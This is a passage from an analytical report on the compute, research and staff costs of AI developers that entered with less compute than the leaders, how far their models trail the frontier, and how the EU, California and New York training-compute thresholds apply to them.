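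Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note, says that broader indices show no matching break in 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use longer answers.

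Those indices do show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and some observers credit AI-assisted research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

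Which explanation is right matters for followers. Other developers copied reasoning training within months, so if the acceleration comes from a new method, it may soon reach them too. If it comes from larger training runs, or from AI systems that only the leaders can use, followers would fall further behind.

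## Developers that entered with less compute

Several companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute or less have trained models that trail the best by between three months and a year. The best known is DeepSeek, which put the cost of one final training run at less than $6 million. That figure covers only a small part of what the model cost to develop, and DeepSeek trained it on its own chips, so it doesn't show that almost any start-up could do the same. MiniMax and Zhipu, which rent their chips, each spend well over $100 million a year on research compute.

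### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the time each stage took on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, training on longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent:

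2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips in about 57 days, so it paid no rent. Renting H100s for the same number of chip-hours would cost $7.6 million at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour.

The number of GPU-hours DeepSeek reported is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, or 35% of the chip's 16-bit speed, which is in the normal range. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit numbers, and the same rate is about 17% of the chip's faster 8-bit speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours from general scaling formulas, about 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported.

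*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many GPU-hours to train (30.84 million) and performed no better. Both companies got about the same number of operations out of each GPU-hour. V3 needed fewer GPU-hours because it activates 37 billion parameters per token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion.

DeepSeek states that its reported cost for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. At three companies with better-documented spending, final runs made up 10% to 23% of research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the research compute behind V3 would have cost $25–58 million at the same rental price. A hypothetical team of 150 researchers, at the $100,000 to $200,000 a year that DeepSeek pays junior staff, would add $15–30 million. V3 would then have cost roughly $40–90 million, or seven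 to 16 times the reported figure.

This estimate still assumes that DeepSeek could rent chips by the hour. At the illustrative price of $40,000 per chip, buying 2,048 would cost about $82 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation and had spent around $1.6 billion on servers, some of which High-Flyer used for trading. V3 is therefore good evidence that a near-frontier training run can be cheap, but it does little to show that a company can reach that level by renting chips.

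Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost little by comparison. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that this step took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That is about 5% of V3's hours, well below the 20% of R1's compute that Erben and colleagues reported for post-training.

### Experiments cost more than final runs

MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the accounts to work out how much of each company's research compute went into the models it released. They estimated the FLOP for each model, converted the totals into GPU-hours, and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3.00.

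MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, 22.6% of it on final training runs. Final runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. The companies spent the rest on trial runs of various sizes, generating training data, and models they never released.

Followers might experiment less because the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax's figure fits this, but it depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. They also note that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

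For these two followers, total research compute cost between four and eight times as much as the final runs. On that basis, a firm that pays $19 million in rent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP should expect to spend $84–155 million on research compute in total. For older models, Cottier and colleagues estimated a total of at most four times the cost of the final run.

In November 2025, CNBC reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's staff replied that the number was not official, and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it was research and experiments.

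The gap between these companies and the leaders is much wider in total spending than in final runs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. For research compute and running models together, MiniMax spent $180 million in nine months and Z.ai spent $192 million in six. If both companies kept up that pace all year, Anthropic spent almost 11 times as much as they did combined.

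MiniMax rents all its research compute and Z.ai rents most of its own, so they are a better test of the argument about renting than DeepSeek is. Renting let them enter without owning a data centre, but entry was still expensive because a company must keep paying rent for as long as it keeps experimenting. In the periods covered by their accounts, MiniMax spent about $6 for every dollar of revenue and Z.ai almost $12, compared with about $2 at Anthropic.

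### Staff, data and training environments

Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, about 40% as much as it spent on research compute. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in nine months, about a third as much as it spent on research compute. That payroll is small for a technology company but large for a start-up with $53 million in revenue. Dolphin Research, which analyses companies for investors, reports that Z.ai had fewer than 1,000 employees and MiniMax fewer than 400, with around three quarters of them in research and development. A MiniMax researcher cost about 160,000 yuan ($22,000) a month.

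Companies disclose much less about what they pay for data. Much of the text online is free to download, but using it can be legally risky. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. A settlement that large would have bankrupted most of the companies discussed here.

Training environments for reinforcement learning are another cost. An environment might be a copy of an office program with a list of tasks to complete in it. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. A developer may need environments for many kinds of task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, computer tasks and following instructions, each with its own data and scoring, and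 then distilled them into one model.

Small developers can share some of this work. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, runs a public collection of environments that anyone can add to. It is less clear whether shared environments are as good as the private ones that leading developers buy.

### Three kinds of entrant

The companies that have entered with little compute fall into three groups:

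- mid-sized firms with rich backers, which train their own models and spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more
- firms that adapt another developer's open-weight model
- small teams that train a model from scratch for a few million dollars

The table below lists eight of these developers, with Elon Musk's xAI as a contrast. Lags based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are the time since a closed model first reached at least the same score in Epoch AI's data. The other lags come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026) and published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). "Est." marks an estimate.

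| Developer | Compute of best-documented model (FLOP) | Stated cost of final run | Funding or yearly compute spending | Chips | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: 9.7 × 10²⁴ (est.) | $5.6 million (V3) | $7.4 billion raised in June 2026 | Owned (V3) | 8 (V4 Pro, CAISI) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 5.8 × 10²⁴ (est.) | None official | Over $1.5 billion raised by end of 2025 (est.) | Partly rented | 5 (K2.6, ECI, est.) |
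| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-4.7: 4.4 × 10²⁴ (est.) | None | $216 million a year on research compute | Mostly rented | 6 (GLM-5.2, CAISI) |
| MiniMax | All 2025 models together: about 10²⁵ (est.) | $0.5 million (M1, reinforcement learning only) | $141 million a year on research compute | Rented | – |
| Mistral | Large 2: 2.1 × 10²⁵ (est.) | None | €2.8 billion raised by September 2025 | Rented, building its own | – |
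| Allen Institute | Olmo 3 32B: 1.1 × 10²⁴ (est.) | $2.75 million | $152 million in grants for open models | Rented | – |
| Arcee | Trinity Large: 1.3 × 10²⁴ (est.) | $20 million for the whole Trinity family, including staff | About $50 million raised | Rented | – |
| Prime Intellect | INTELLECT-1: 6 × 10²² (est.) | None | Over $20 million raised by early 2025 | Rented and contributed | – |
| xAI | Grok 4: 5 × 10²⁶ (est.) | None; $490 million (est.) | About $42 billion raised by January 2026 (est.) | Owned | 3 (Grok 4, ECI, est.) |

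A developer's best-documented model is often not its newest. By late 2026, releases included DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, Mistral's Large 4 and xAI's Grok 4.7.

### How far the mid-sized firms trail

The estimated lag depends heavily on who chooses the tests. *DeepSeek-V4*, which reports results on tests DeepSeek chose, puts the model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. CAISI, an American agency assessing a Chinese model, committed to its tests in advance and found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

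In CAISI's tests, the gap between V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied widely by task. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. On a set of mostly unpublished abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

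Other comparisons show the same difference between public and private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data by accident. Private tests therefore show more reliably what a newcomer has achieved, though there are fewer of them.

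GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, came closer to the frontier than V4 Pro. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that it trailed by 3.4 months on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

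When the top score has just jumped, measuring a model's lag in months can make it look closer to the frontier than it is. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, about the same as GPT-5.4 a few months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is the strongest example of a follower that has nearly caught up. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 Pro. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it within three points of Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. But UK AISI and CAISI found in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

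Kimi K3 also did badly on a hard test of office work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* asks models to do tax work and counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash passed 1.2% of the time, GLM-5.3 0.4%, and Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 never passed. The followers' scores are too close to zero to rank them, but they suggest that the followers cannot yet do work that the leaders have only begun to do.

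### The cheap entrants are getting expensive

As of late 2026, DeepSeek is no longer a small developer. V4 Pro took about three times as much pre-training compute as V3. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company lacked chips because of export bans and had never lacked money. Yet in June 2026 it took outside investment for the first time. Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, reports that the deal valued the company at more than $50 billion.

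A second funding round of about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) was under way in October. According to *DeepSeek 完成史上最大规模融资* (宋, 2026), DeepSeek's revenue had by then reached a rate of $1 billion a year, partly because it had raised its prices. That is more than twice the revenue limit for a small developer. *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (Global Times, 2026) says that computing power is the main reason for the new round and that DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. An industry analyst it cites expects most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion parameters in 2027.

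DeepSeek is spending more to stay near the frontier, as Sutton's model of endogenous sunk costs predicts. The alternative is to compete on price. 宋 describes low cost as the Chinese developers' main advantage over the best foreign models, and their releases that autumn fit this. For example, MiniMax said that M3.1 Flash costs users 70% less than its predecessor and runs almost three times as fast.

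Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, has said the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

### Mistral and xAI

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, shows that money and compute are not enough to produce the best model. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as GPT-4 and six times as much as DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed it on most public benchmarks five months later. Mistral has kept growing without the best model by selling to European companies and governments that want a local supplier.

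xAI entered in the same year with far more capital. It built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 122 days, and in July 2025, a little over two years after its founding, it released Grok 4. On the ECI the model was level with OpenAI's o3 from three months before. xAI could buy its way close to the frontier, but this took tens of billions of dollars.

xAI gained surprisingly little from its extra compute. DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months after Grok 4, scores within one point of it in Epoch AI's data. Its training used an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, but the difference is large even if that figure is several times too high. A developer that releases a model a few months later can therefore roughly match the leader with less than a hundredth of the compute, provided that another developer has already shown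 how and that the leader used its compute badly.

### Starting from another developer's model

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025, building it on Z.ai's base model GLM-4.5-Air. The company trained it for about two months on 512 H200s, chips slightly better than the H100. At $2.74 per chip per hour, that comes to about $2 million. Z.ai had already paid for the pre-training, so a start-up with little money could offer a capable reasoning model.

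Adapting a model can also be a large project. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in March 2026. An employee said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the finished model's compute. If so, Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5 implies that Cursor used about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own, three times as much as Moonshot. Renting that compute would have cost around $33 million. Cursor had raised billions of dollars, and it could use its customers' programming work to decide what to train for.

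Firms that train further on an open model can get as close to the frontier as the best open model, and closer in their own speciality. But they will be as far behind the frontier as their base model unless their own training makes up the difference.

### Small teams that train from scratch

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, publishes its data and code as well as its models. It put the cost of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million, based on 1,024 H100s running for 56 days at $2 per GPU-hour. The model did well against open models of its size, which is a much easier standard than the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier performance within a year, but large companies such as Alibaba and Google trained most of the best small models.

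Arcee, an American start-up with about 30 employees, trained Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters of which 13 billion are active. The final run used 2,048 B300s for 33 days, or 1.6 million GPU-hours. Arcee says the whole Trinity family cost $20 million, including staff and data. At the $6.10 an hour that Nebius charged for a B300 in May 2026, the final run would cost $9.9 million, about half the total. That is a much larger share than at MiniMax or Z.ai.

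Arcee seems to have saved money by running few experiments and relying on methods that others had published. It compared Trinity Large with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which was then almost ten months old and had been behind the best closed models. The project cost about 40% of the money Arcee had raised, so the company could not afford many failures.

Magic matched the base version of V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, but it is a less clear example of a small team. Although its final run was inexpensive, the company had raised about $465 million by August 2024.

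A team without a large cluster can try to pool chips from many places. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips exchange updates after every step. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024, each site trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps before exchanging compressed updates with the others. This cut traffic between sites about 400-fold. Thirty contributors supplied up to 112 H100s at a time across three continents, and the 10-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens in 42 days.

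The method worked, but INTELLECT-1 was far from the frontier, scoring about as well as Meta's smaller Llama 2 models, which were then 16 months old. A later project, Covenant-72B (2026), trained a model seven times as large on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, with participants who could join and leave over the internet. Its developers compared it with Llama 2 70B, from July 2023. Pooling has so far given small teams access to chips, but less than a tenth of the compute that the mid-sized firms use for one model.

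### Developers that left

Several well-funded entrants gave up before they ran out of money. Inflection, an American company that had raised about $1.5 billion, announced in March 2024 that its newest model came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Within two weeks, Microsoft had hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to the models, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses.

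Amazon did something similar in June 2024 with Adept, which had raised about $415 million to build AI agents. Adept said that continuing to develop its own general models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. In August, Google rehired the two founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, along with about 30 of its 130 employees, and reportedly paid $2.7 billion. Character.AI said it would rely more on other developers' models.

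The Chinese company 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025 and began building products on DeepSeek's. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025, but two of its co-founders left for OpenAI the following January. It stayed in the market, and in November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 2 Mini, the company's small open model, a score of 20.

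These deals can make entry much less risky for investors than the sunk cost suggests, provided a large company wants to hire the team. Inflection's investors, for example, reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in. But each deal also removes a competitor and strengthens a leader, so the deals encourage people to start companies without increasing the number that stay in the market.

Continued funding, rather than technical success, separated the firms that stayed from Inflection, which had a model near the frontier when it left. Z.ai and MiniMax raised money on the stock market, a hedge fund backed DeepSeek, and the chip-equipment maker ASML led Mistral's largest funding round. CAISI notes that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in the six months after it went public.

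## Thresholds on a model's training compute

Public estimates put the best-documented models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai below 10²⁵ FLOP, the main threshold in the EU's AI Act. The thresholds in California and New York are ten times higher. Lawmakers excluded such firms partly on purpose, because they wanted to spare developers with little money. The exclusion becomes a fault when a model below the threshold has the capabilities that made lawmakers want to examine the models above it.

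### Why lawmakers count compute

A regulator that wants to examine powerful models before their release needs a measure available before then. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best one so far. A developer has to plan a large training run and reserve chips for it, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before the run starts. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or methods. Scores on ability tests are available only during or after training, and developers can game them. Compute is harder to game because, with a given method, a smaller run produces a worse model, though some developers may still try to stay below a threshold.

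Training compute also tracks the cost of a run. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. They assumed a rent of $1.80 per GPU-hour, which they called optimistic, and their figures imply that the chips run at about 70% of top speed, which is faster than usual for large runs. At 40% of top speed and the October 2026 rent of $2.74 per GPU-hour, the two runs would cost $19 million and $190 million.

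If experiments add as much as they did at MiniMax and Z.ai, research compute costs $84–155 million for a developer that trains at 10²⁵ FLOP and $840 million to $1.5 billion for one that trains at 10²⁶. A small developer, with a yearly compute budget below $680 million, can therefore reach the EU's threshold but not the American ones.

Whether it matters that a threshold misses a follower depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act targets models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced ones, and the European Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. A model that trails the frontier by eight months may therefore fall outside the definition even if it is better than every model that existed when the Act passed. California's law targets catastrophic risk, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths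 or over $1 billion in damage. A model that can contribute to such harm is no less dangerous when more advanced models exist.

The second standard is harder for a compute threshold to meet. If a dangerous ability appears first in the leaders' models, a regulator may have only about half a year before a follower's model has it too, perhaps with far less compute. That estimate is roughly GLM-5.2's lag in cyber capabilities.

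### The EU's two thresholds

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass this threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also test the model, including with adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

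These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

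The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a second threshold at 10²³ FLOP. Above it, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, is an exception. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU also need a representative there.

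Renting enough compute for 10²³ FLOP costs about $190,000 at October 2026 prices, so the EU's lighter rules reach even very small firms. Orrick's *EU Commission – Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission's working paper had proposed a threshold of 10²². The Commission raised it after concluding that its examples of models below 10²³ came from academic groups and non-profits doing research and were not representative of the models the Act should cover.

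Developers that release a model free of charge under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties and need no EU representative. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, so an open-weight developer whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP takes on the full set of duties at once.

### What counts towards the EU total

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For the 10²⁵ threshold, a provider should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, and an estimate may be off by up to 30%.

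Providers must also count the compute that generates synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model, unless the data is publicly available. This includes discarded examples, so a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

The compute used to train a teacher model does not count toward a student's total, even though much of the student's ability may come from it. Of the teacher's compute, only the small amount used to generate private training data counts. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If a developer collects 100 billion tokens from a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, it adds 2 × 10²² FLOP to its total, or 0.2% of the threshold. Distillation therefore lowers the legal total by almost as much compute as it saves.

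The legal total also excludes experiments that only teach the staff something, safety tests, and the training of separate models that score answers. Since experiments take most of the research compute, the total leaves out most of the compute developers use. A developer that uses a lot of compute on research to find an efficient method reports a smaller total as a result.

Training after release still adds to a model's compute total, because the Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of one life cycle. Later training can therefore push an existing model over the threshold, so providers whose models start below it have to keep counting compute.

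Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone. They pointed out that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added little, and that developers fine-tune the same model many times. That advice is now outdated. Composer 2, the programming model that Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, got about a quarter of its compute from the base model. Counting only pre-training gives it 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, while counting everything gives it about 2.3 × 10²⁵, more than twice the threshold.

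### Firms that adapt someone else's model

A firm that modifies another company's model normally becomes its provider under EU law only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further, using about nine times as much compute as the limit. This further training alone exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, so Composer 2 would count as a model with systemic risk unless its focus on programming makes it too narrow to be general-purpose.

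Most adaptations are much smaller. DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 with about 5% of V3's GPU-hours. Another firm doing the same work would have been far below the one-third limit and had no duties as a provider. Yet turning base models into reasoning models has produced one of the largest recent gains in ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

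The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit for now and describes the rule as forward-looking. A firm whose modification does reach it has to document only its own changes, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case the modified model also poses systemic risk, and the firm takes on the heavier duties.

### Exceptions in both directions

A provider above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures do not help its case, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk rather than proof that there is none. A follower whose model is clearly behind the frontier could use this procedure to avoid the heavier duties, though it would first have to pay for evidence and lawyers.

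The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It considers criteria such as the model's number of parameters, data, abilities and number of users. This gives the EU a way to reach a capable follower that used little compute. But someone has to notice the model first, whereas the provider of a model above the threshold must report it.

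### California and New York

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first American threshold. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to report how they protected the models from theft, and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. No developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold by July 2024. The order is no longer in force, and the thresholds discussed here come from two states.

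California's legislature first tried to combine compute with cost in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the compute cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Whether a training run met the cost test would have depended on rental prices for compute. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would pass the test at October 2026 prices, but not by Heim and Koessler's estimate for 2024.

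The law he signed in September 2025, SB 53, dropped the cost test. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. An analysis for the California Legislature says they must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and issue a report on each model they release.

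According to a second California Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill by raising the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, dropping independent audits, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. Sparing small firms was an explicit aim. A statement in another analysis for the California Legislature says the covered companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

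New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The threshold is again 10²⁶, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that the total includes compute used for later training or fine-tuning of an earlier model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), all developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report, while firms that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are exempt.

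The amendment brought New York's law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the $500 million revenue limit and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

As first signed, RAISE also covered a model distilled from a larger frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. That clause, later deleted, would have mattered a great deal for followers, because $5 million pays for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at October 2026 prices, a quarter of the EU's threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version uses California's definition of covered models, which has no explicit rule for distillation.

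### Which entrants the thresholds cover

The table applies the thresholds to entrants with public compute estimates, and to GPT-5 for comparison. It assumes that each developer supplies its model commercially in the EU, California and New York.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | EU general-purpose rules (10²³) | EU systemic-risk rules (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 6 × 10²² | No | No | No |
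| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Borderline | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
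| Composer 2 (Cursor) | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The figure for R1 is from Epoch AI. MiniMax is missing because the only estimate covers all its 2025 models combined. Together they took about 10²⁵ FLOP, so each one was below the EU's higher threshold.

EU law covers nearly all of these developers, but most of them only under the lighter rules. The mid-sized Chinese firms are within a factor of 2.5 of the higher threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro is 3% below it. If that estimate covers only pre-training, the model is probably over the threshold, because adding 5% for post-training, the share DeepSeek needed to make R1, gives 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

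Small teams can cross the threshold too. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 the only model available in the EU that had officially passed 10²⁵ FLOP was Inflection-2, from a start-up with about 70 employees.

The American thresholds cover only xAI among the entrants in the table. They may also miss GPT-5, a leader's flagship model, since the speculative estimate of its training compute is below 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek roughly tripled its pre-training compute in the 16 months between V3 and V4 Pro, and at that rate it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2029.

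### How long a threshold covers a capability

A fixed threshold gradually loses its hold on any given ability, because later developers need less compute to reach it. With a halving time of h months, matching a model that first took C₀ FLOP requires C₀ × 2^(−t/h) after t months. Setting this equal to the threshold L and solving for t gives the time until a newcomer can reach the same ability without crossing it:

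T = h × log₂(C₀ / L)

If the first model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the EU threshold is 10²⁵, the ratio is five. With a halving time of eight months, T is 8 × log₂ 5, or about 19 months. The result depends heavily on the halving time, so the table uses three of the estimates discussed earlier.

| Compute of the first model | Halving in 13 months | Halving in 8 months | Halving in 3.6 months |
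|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 13 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 30 months | 19 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 43 months | 27 months | 12 months |
| 50 times | 73 months | 45 months | 20 months |

GPT-4 allows a rough check of the halving time of about eight months. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 after training it with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate, a run below 10²⁵ FLOP should have been able to match it by the end of 2023, before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. DeepSeek's V3, a better model, appeared in December 2024 and used less than a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, which fits that rate.

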